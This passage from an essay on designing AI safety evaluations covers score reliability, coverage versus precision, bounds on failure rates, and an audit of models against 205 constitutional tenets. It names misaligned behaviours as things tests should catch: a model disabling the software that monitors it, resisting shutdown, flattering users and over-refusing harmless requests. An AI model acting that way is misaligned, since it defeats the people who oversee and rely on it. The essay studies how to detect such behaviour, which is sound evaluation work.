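The first term is the shrinkage from unreliability, and the second is the correlation added by correlated errors. If both reliabilities are 0.41 and the errors correlate at 0.50, scores for two unrelated behaviours will have an expected correlation of about 0.30. In a battery with separate items for each dimension, the second term is close to zero unless something such as a judge's bias links the scores.

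Some of the overlap in Petri is deliberate. Anthropic found that judges sometimes flagged a transcript as misaligned merely to draw attention to something in it. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing" gave judges another place to record such things and seemed to improve the main scores. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a few of the current default dimensions also assess the audit itself, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario. The number of default dimensions therefore overstates the number of behaviours the tool measures.

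Repeated scenarios raise a separate problem. In the 2025 results, each scenario supplied 25 of a model's scores on a dimension, one for every pairing of auditor and judge. Anthropic describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals but does not explain how it calculated them, and neither do the 2026 results. Readers cannot tell whether the intervals allow for the repetition. If they do not, they are too narrow for any conclusion about new scenarios. With m scores per scenario, and a correlation of c between two scores from the same scenario,

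correct variance = variance assuming independence × (1 + (m − 1)c)

If the correlation c is 0.3, the correct interval is 2.9 times as wide as the one that assumes independence for 25 scores per scenario, and 1.6 times as wide for the six scores per scenario in the 2026 results. The correlation will often be high, because a scenario that cannot elicit a behaviour gets the lowest score from nearly every auditor and judge.

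To compare two models, the evaluator can avoid the problem by first averaging each model's scores on each scenario. She then subtracts one model's averages from the other's and computes the standard error from the 111 differences. Any bias a judge has towards one of the models would remain.

### Borrowing from related dimensions

If models that flatter users usually defer to them as well, a model's deference score is also evidence of how much it flatters. An evaluator can estimate flattery from both scores, giving more weight to the deference score when the correlation is high and the flattery score is unreliable. Psychologists have analysed 13 short scales together in this way with a multidimensional *Rasch model*, a form of item response theory that gives every item the same discrimination. Each scale has its own θ, and the analysis estimates the correlations between the scales along with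 the scores.

The table shows what an evaluator could gain with 13 dimensions of four items each. The calculations are based on a correlation of 0.15 between items in the same dimension, equal and known correlations between the dimensions' true levels, and independent errors.

| Correlation between dimensions | Reliability of each score | Items per dimension for the same reliability without borrowing |
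|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 7 or 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 12 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the battery's 52 items provide as much information as about 154 items would, with no extra calls. This improves estimates on average but makes them worse for unusual models.

Suppose that a model flatters 2 standard deviations more than average and is exactly average on the other 12 dimensions. Statistical estimates from few items are pulled towards the average, because an extreme score is partly luck. Using only the four flattery items, the expected estimate is 0.83. If the evaluator also borrows from the other dimensions, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between dimensions, the estimate falls to 0.46 because the other 12 scores are ordinary. The estimates for those 12 dimensions rise to 0.11, although the model is exactly average on them. For a model that is 2 standard deviations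 above average on all 13 dimensions, borrowing raises the flattery estimate from 0.83 to 1.74, much closer to the true value. Borrowing is therefore accurate for models that follow the usual pattern, but it pulls the estimates for all other models towards that pattern.

In safety tests, the unusual model may be the best one, and borrowing information between scores can underrate it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones that sound risky, with correlations of about −0.7 between refusing the first and answering the second. If a model is 1.5 standard deviations better than average at both, and each score has a reliability of 0.41, separate scoring gives an expected estimate of 0.62 for each ability. Borrowing between the scores lowers both estimates to 0.26, because it treats much of the model's success in avoiding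 the usual trade-off as noise.

The correlations may also be wrong for the models being tested. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) report that scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 language models, but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 well-known ones. An evaluator who applied the first figure to models like those 188 would adjust their scores in the wrong direction. When several dimensions are scored from the same transcripts, their errors are also correlated, because a judge's general dislike of a transcript can affect every score. Unless the analysis allows for this, it will treat the shared error as a real correlation between dimensions and borrow information between them on that basis.

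Some methods go further and skip whole benchmarks, predicting their results from the others. These predictions are based on how scores usually vary together, so they will miss a change if a developer has recently trained a model in a way that affects only the skipped behaviour. An evaluator who uses results from other benchmarks to estimate a score should therefore also publish the score calculated without them, and run more items wherever the two differ widely.

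### Different items for different models

Another method, *matrix sampling*, is used in school surveys. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, and different pupils get different parts. Together the pupils cover the whole pool, so the survey can report on a broad curriculum without giving any pupil a long test.

An evaluator with 20 models and 20 calls for each could likewise run 400 different flattery items once each, instead of giving every model the same 20. With the variances used earlier, 0.09 for differences between items that affect all models and 0.12 for everything else, this reduces the standard error of the average flattery rate across the 20 models from about 7 percentage points to about 2. A shared set of 20 items could easily be unusually likely to elicit flattery, and running it on more models would not correct this.

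Matrix sampling is the worse design for comparing two of the models, because one may have received more tempting items than the other. Calibrated difficulties can correct some of this, but they require the same upfront work as in adaptive testing. Matrix sampling therefore suits questions about models as a group, such as how common flattery is among this year's chatbots or which kinds of situation provoke it most.

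### Nominal and effective coverage

A battery's *nominal coverage* is the number of dimensions it reports scores on. Its *effective coverage* is the number of independent ways those scores distinguish models. If two dimensions always rank models identically, the second adds only to nominal coverage.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common sources of variation in their eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm. Two factors are enough by some statistical criteria, and the researchers are confident only that there are at least two. The eight scores therefore measure perhaps two or three distinct ways in which these models differ.

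An average of all eight benchmarks can combine scores that reward opposite behaviour. Four of the benchmarks measure refusal strictness, but one of them, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for being less strict. When the researchers averaged it with two of the other three, 25 adaptive items reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores first raised the correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of their methods of choosing items produced, and it required no extra calls. However, it changed what the average means, because a high score now indicates strictness rather than good behaviour on every test.

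Sha and Zhao propose a single number for effective coverage. They break the differences between models into independent directions and take each direction's share of the variance:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Effective dimensionality is 2 when two directions each account for half the variance in scores, and 1.2 when one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%. The six scores on one popular leaderboard had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. For MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which range from biology to economics, it was 1.1, so a model's rank in one subject nearly determines its rank in the others.

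All of these test ability, and a generally stronger model tends to do better on all of them. Dispositions may be less correlated, so a behavioural battery could have higher effective coverage. Effective coverage also depends on which models are tested, because a dimension on which they all score the same adds nothing to it. Such a dimension may still be worth watching in future models.

A short battery can also have a misleadingly high effective dimensionality, because noise makes its dimensions look more distinct than they are. If a battery has 36 dimensions whose true levels all correlate at 0.5, the effective dimensionality of the true levels is 3.7. If each score has a reliability of 0.41 and the errors are independent, the observed correlations shrink to about 0.21 and the effective dimensionality rises to 14.4. Spreading the same calls over more dimensions would raise it further. Sha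 and Zhao treat their measure as an upper limit for related reasons. Their most varied benchmark, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight directions were distinguishable from chance, and only two or three reappeared reliably when they split the models into halves.

An evaluator can apply the same check to a battery by splitting each dimension's items into two halves and looking for patterns that appear in both. This requires at least two items per dimension. The items must also come from different transcripts, or shared errors will produce the same pattern in both halves even when there is no real effect.

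### What a shortened benchmark inherits

Both studies of safety benchmarks judge a short test by how well it reproduces the long one. A short test can do this perfectly and still measure safety poorly, because it copies whatever the long test gets wrong. AdvBench, for example, scores responses by matching strings of text, so it counts a refusal as compliance if the wording is unexpected and the match fails. A good short version will reproduce that error. A 25-item subset of a benchmark with no long conversations also can't show how a model behaves after an hour of argument.

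Suppose that a full benchmark correlates at 0.50 with how safely models behave in real use, and that a short version correlates at 0.94 with the benchmark. If the short version's errors are unrelated to real behaviour, its correlation with that behaviour will be 0.50 × 0.94, or 0.47. Shortening the test barely lowers the correlation, but the gap between the benchmark and real behaviour remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer their own short tests as a cheaper way to obtain the benchmarks' results, not as evidence that those results predict safety in deployment. An evaluator who saves several hundred calls by shortening a benchmark could use some of them to test situations that the benchmark leaves out.

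## How the purpose of the test decides between coverage and precision

Whether an evaluator should use spare calls to test new behaviours or to add items for the old ones depends on how the results will be used. Rough scores are enough for a developer who wants a list of things to look into next week, but not for a regulator who has to sign a certificate.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser made this argument about tests for people in *Psychological tests and personnel decisions* (1965, first published in 1957), where they judged a test by the decisions it improves. They borrowed two terms from communications engineering. *Bandwidth* is the range of questions a test helps to answer, and *fidelity* is how accurately it answers each one. The underlying decision theory came from Abraham Wald in 1947, and Hamline University credits Cronbach and Gleser with first applying it to measurement.

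### When a rough answer is worth having

Cronbach and Gleser's bandwidth-fidelity argument is that an interview covering a dozen subjects roughly can be more useful than an aptitude test that measures one thing accurately, because rough guidance on twelve decisions may do more good than accurate guidance on one.

Suppose a developer has several versions of a model and, for each behaviour, keeps the training from the version that scores best. If true levels and errors are normally distributed, the expected gain from each choice is proportional to the correlation between scores and true levels. This correlation equals the square root of the reliability. With an inter-item correlation of 0.15, it is 0.88 for 20 items and 0.64 for four, so a choice based on four items gives 73% of the expected gain of a choice based on 20. With 240 calls, the developer can test 60 behaviours with four items each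 or 12 behaviours with 20 items each, so the wider battery gives about 3.6 times the total expected gain.

This result depends on four premises:

1. The developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours matter most.
2. Gains and losses add up, so good choices on some behaviours make up for bad ones on others.
3. She can reverse a wrong choice cheaply.
4. She can follow up a rough score with a better test before anything important depends on it.

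The last three premises don't hold for a final release decision. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't withdraw the model, because anyone can keep a copy. If the company runs the model only on its own servers, it can withdraw it but can't undo the harm already done. A final decision also leaves no time for a better test, and a low rate of flattery doesn't make up for helping someone poison people. The first premise still holds, because the company doesn't know which behaviour will cause trouble. A release decision therefore needs both breadth and precision, and 240 calls can't provide both, however they are divided. The best a developer can do is test widely while she can still retrain the model, then concentrate the final test on the few behaviours that could stop the release.

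Four common purposes call for different divisions of the budget:

| Purpose | Error that matters most | Where the budget should go |
|---|---|---|
| Finding any serious problem | Overlooking a behaviour altogether | Many dimensions with few items each |
| Ranking models | Models' particular reactions to items, and chance | Few dimensions with many shared items, or one overall average |
| Describing one model's profile | Error in the gap between two of its scores | Fewer dimensions, chosen beforehand, with at least 20 items each |
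| Certifying a low failure rate | Passing a model that fails too often | Almost entirely on the certified behaviours |

### Finding any serious problem

For some behaviours, one clear instance is enough to act on. If a model disables the software that monitors it, nobody needs an accurate failure rate before investigating. The evaluator needs to know her chance of seeing the behaviour at all. If the model fails in a proportion p of situations, and the items are independent draws from those situations,

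chance of at least one failure in n items = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 5%, this chance is 0.19 for four items and 0.64 for 20. Raising it to 0.95 takes 59 items.

Long scales do better on these figures, but they can't reveal a fault in a behaviour they don't test. Suppose that one of 60 behaviours is faulty and the model never fails on the others. A wide battery tests all 60 with four items each. A narrow one tests 12, chosen at random, with 20 items each, so it has a one in five chance of including the faulty behaviour. The table shows each battery's chance of seeing at least one failure.

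| Failure rate of the faulty behaviour | 12 × 20 | 60 × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The wide battery is far better at finding frequent failures but barely better at finding rare ones. When p is small, the chance of seeing a failure in n items is roughly n × p, so 240 calls give about the same chance however the evaluator spreads them.

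An evaluator who can guess well which behaviours are likely to be faulty has more reason to use the narrow battery. If the faulty behaviour fails 5% of the time, the narrow battery does better when she has more than a 29% chance of including that behaviour among the 12 she tests. If it fails 50% of the time, that chance would have to exceed 94%.

### Ranking models and describing one model

Very short scales are too imprecise to rank models on a single dimension. In the earlier flattery example, four items could separate two models only if their rates differed by at least about 48 points. But an evaluator who wants to rank models on their average over all 60 dimensions can use all 240 items together. With the same error variance of 0.12 per item, the smallest detectable difference in the average is about 6 points, provided that errors on different items are independent. They would not be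 independent if, for example, the judge disliked one model's style. Ranking ten models also involves 45 pairwise comparisons, so at the 5% level about two pairs will appear to differ even if all ten models are equal.

A profile compares one model's scores with each other, for example to show a developer whether the model is more prone to flattery or to carelessness with data. The two scores come from different items, so differences between items no longer cancel. With a variance of 0.21 per item, as in the flattery example, the gap between two scores has to reach about 28 points to be statistically significant with 20 items per dimension, and about 64 points with four.

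Raw rates also depend on how tempting each set of items is. It is therefore more informative to ask whether the model stands further above other models on flattery than on carelessness. If both scores have reliability R and correlate at r across models,

reliability of the difference = (R − r)/(1 − r)

When the true levels of two dimensions correlate at 0.50 and the inter-item correlation is 0.15, the difference between their scores has a reliability of 0.64 with 20 items per dimension and 0.26 with four. The shape of a profile depends on these differences, so it is less reliable than the individual scores.

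Personnel psychologists later used the phrase "bandwidth-fidelity dilemma" for a related dispute over whether to measure broad traits or narrow ones. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, defended broad measures for predicting overall job performance. A reply, *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, argued that several measures of single traits predict and explain performance better than a combined score. One reason to keep narrow scores separate in the data is that an evaluator can add them up later but cannot recover them from a total. If each narrow score is based on only four items, though, the total may be the only score precise enough to publish.

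### Certifying a low failure rate

An evaluator who sees no failures cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

upper bound after n items without a failure = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in four items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 53%. With none in 20, it is 14%. The University of York describes the two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the calculation and gives 60% and 17%. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of complications they have not yet encountered. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend approximating the upper bound as 3/n when there are more than 30 patients. For four items, that would give 75% instead of 53%.

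Certifying that a failure rate is below 5% takes 59 items without a failure, and certifying that it is below 1% takes 299. A budget of 240 calls is therefore enough to certify four behaviours at the 5% limit and none at the 1% limit.

Good models can also fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 items. If the evaluator uses 93 items and allows one failure, a pass still supports the 5% limit, and this model's chance of passing rises from 55% to 76%. Making good models less likely to fail takes more items, which leaves fewer for other behaviours.

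Upper bounds for individual dimensions become misleading when an evaluator combines them. If a model has no failures on 60 dimensions with four items each, the upper bound for every dimension is 53%. Treating those bounds as likely rates would suggest that the model fails about half the time, yet the 240 clean items put its average failure rate across dimensions below about 1.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding pessimism in medicine. Both figures are correct, because one dimension could have a high failure rate even when the average is low. A model that failed half the time on one dimension and never on the others would have an average failure rate of 0.8%, and would pass all four items on the faulty dimension one time in 16.

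*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations about decisions. It recommends starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution representing what is already known. Suppose that results from earlier models justify a prior equivalent to 19 clean items. After four more clean items, the upper bound is 12%, instead of the 53% it would be without the prior. The prior alone gives 15%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the earlier models. This may be enough to decide what to test next. For a certificate, someone other than the developer should choose the prior. Even then, a new model may be the first to behave differently.

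### False alarms over sixty dimensions

An evaluator who tests 60 dimensions separately at the 5% level can expect three false alarms when nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%.

Suppose she tolerates a failure rate of 10% and flags any dimension on which the model fails two or more of four items. A model that fails exactly 10% of the time on every dimension has a 5.2% chance of being flagged on each, so on average about three of the 60 dimensions are flagged. The usual strict remedy for these false flags, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. She would then flag a dimension only if the model failed all four items. This would reduce the chance of flagging a behaviour with a 30% failure rate from 35% to 0.8%.

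An evaluator using such short scales can hardly control false alarms without also missing most of the real problems. The loose rule is better for a developer looking for leads, because checking three false alarms may take only an afternoon of reading transcripts. Anyone who wants to announce publicly that a model has a problem needs more items first.

### A wide screen followed by a closer look

Two-stage testing is meant to keep both breadth and precision. *Sufficiency and Information Rate of Multi-Stage Statistical Tests* (Bussgang and Marcus, 1965) notes that this approach can save power or processing equipment in the design of phased-array radars. Adaptive testing selects the next item within a dimension, whereas a two-stage battery selects which dimensions get more items.

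With 240 calls, an evaluator could use 120 to give each of 60 dimensions two items. She could then use the other 120 to give 20 new items to each of the six dimensions with the most failures, breaking ties at random. She reports a problem on a dimension if the model fails at least four of its 20 new items. Suppose the model fails 5% of the time on 59 of the dimensions and more often on one faulty dimension. The table compares this plan with a single stage of four items per dimension, in which she reports a problem if the model fails at least two of the four.

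| Failure rate of the faulty behaviour | Chance of reaching the second stage | Chance of a report, two stages | Chance of a report, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The two plans find about the same number of problems, but the single-stage plan produces 0.8 false alarms on average, compared with about 0.1 for the two-stage plan. Requiring three failures out of four would reduce the single-stage figure to 0.03, but a behaviour with a 50% failure rate would then be reported only 31% of the time. The second stage also gives a usable estimate of the failure rate for the behaviours that reach it. That estimate should use only the new items, because some dimensions selected for their first-stage failures will have failed by chance. About six ordinary dimensions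 will fail at least one of their first two items, which looks like a failure rate of at least 50%.

Nearly all the misses happen at the first stage. A behaviour that fails 30% of the time has a 49% chance of passing both of its items, after which it has almost no chance of being tested again in the second stage. The two-stage plan is also slightly worse than a single stage at catching rare but grave failures. If the ordinary behaviours never fail and a grave one fails 5% of the time, the evaluator has a 16% chance of seeing at least one failure, even if she fills any spare places in the second stage at random. A single stage with four items for every dimension gives her a 19% chance.

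Two items also cover few kinds of situation. A model might always flatter in one of the eight kinds that Ye and colleagues identified and never in the other seven. Two randomly chosen items of different kinds would include that kind a quarter of the time, and four would include it half the time. A second stage cannot help if the screen did not test that kind. A judge that fails to recognise the behaviour will also miss it at both stages.

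An evaluator can improve the screen by weighting failures by seriousness, so that one case of resisting shutdown outranks two cases of flattery. She can also reserve places in the second stage for behaviours whose rare failures would do the most damage, regardless of the screen's results. A two-stage battery is safest for a developer who will test again before release, because the later test may catch failures that the first one missed.

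### An audit against 205 tenets

In early 2026, researchers tested how well models follow Claude's constitution, the 30,000-word document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), they split the document into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it broke far fewer of them than older models did.

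The researchers called these rules tenets. For each tenet, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the auditor in Petri and held a conversation of up to 30 turns with the tested model. A judge scored each transcript on 38 dimensions. Other Claude models then reviewed the transcripts with worrying scores to decide whether the tested model had really violated the constitution.

| Model | Transcripts | Confirmed violations | Violation rate |
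|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 15 | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 33 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 30 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 31 | 15.0% |

The design used roughly one transcript per tenet. The researchers saved money by not repeating tenets to average out chance. Based on the totals, Sonnet 4 must have missed at least five tenets, while Gemini 3 Pro had at least 62 transcripts beyond one per tenet. Some transcripts also contained several branches, which gave a tenet more than one try.

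One transcript is very little evidence of how often a model breaks a tenet. If the transcript is clean, the formula above gives a 95% upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. A violation proves that the model can break the tenet, but the true rate could be anything from 5% upwards. One transcript per model also can't show which of two models breaks a tenet more often. If both broke it half the time, one would pass and the other fail in half of all audits. The researchers also tried another automated search method, which found violations of some tenets that the first audit had missed.

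The pooled rate is far more precise, because chance errors on 205 tenets largely cancel out. The difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 is 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 18. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differ by only 0.7 standard errors, so the audit can't distinguish them.

Two different models could have the same pooled rate. One might break each tenet 15% of the time, while another might always break the same 31 tenets and never the other 174. Each would show about 31 violations in a single audit, but a developer would need to respond to them quite differently. A second complete audit would distinguish them, because only about five of the first model's 31 violations would recur, compared with all of the second model's.

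The pooled rate can be wrong even when chance error is small. The rate gives every tenet equal weight, so splitting one rule into five would change the result. Claude models also played the auditor and reviewed the flagged transcripts, and any leniency towards their own family would affect all 205 tenets. Across the seven models, the reviewers confirmed only 129 of 310 flagged transcripts. Reviewing a transcript can correct a judge's misreading, but cannot show whether the model would behave the same way again. The researchers only spot-checked unflagged transcripts, so they may have missed violations in them.

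The published rates for Sonnet 4.5 also conflict, with 7.3% in the main results and 3.9% in an appendix. Sonnet 4.6 is better than Sonnet 4.5 by 2.6 standard errors using the higher figure, but by only 1.2 using the lower one. This discrepancy doesn't affect the much larger gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. The cause of that gap is less clear, because Sonnet 4.5 had already improved on Sonnet 4 without special training on the constitution, and the researchers did not credit that training with the whole gap.

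The audit suits a developer who wants to track overall progress and find possible problems to investigate, but it could not certify that a model follows any single tenet. Showing that a model breaks each of the 205 tenets less than 5% of the time would take at least 59 violation-free transcripts per tenet, or 12,095 in all. Generating 20 new transcripts for each of Sonnet 4.6's 20 flagged cases would take only 400 transcripts and show which cases reflect regular behaviour.
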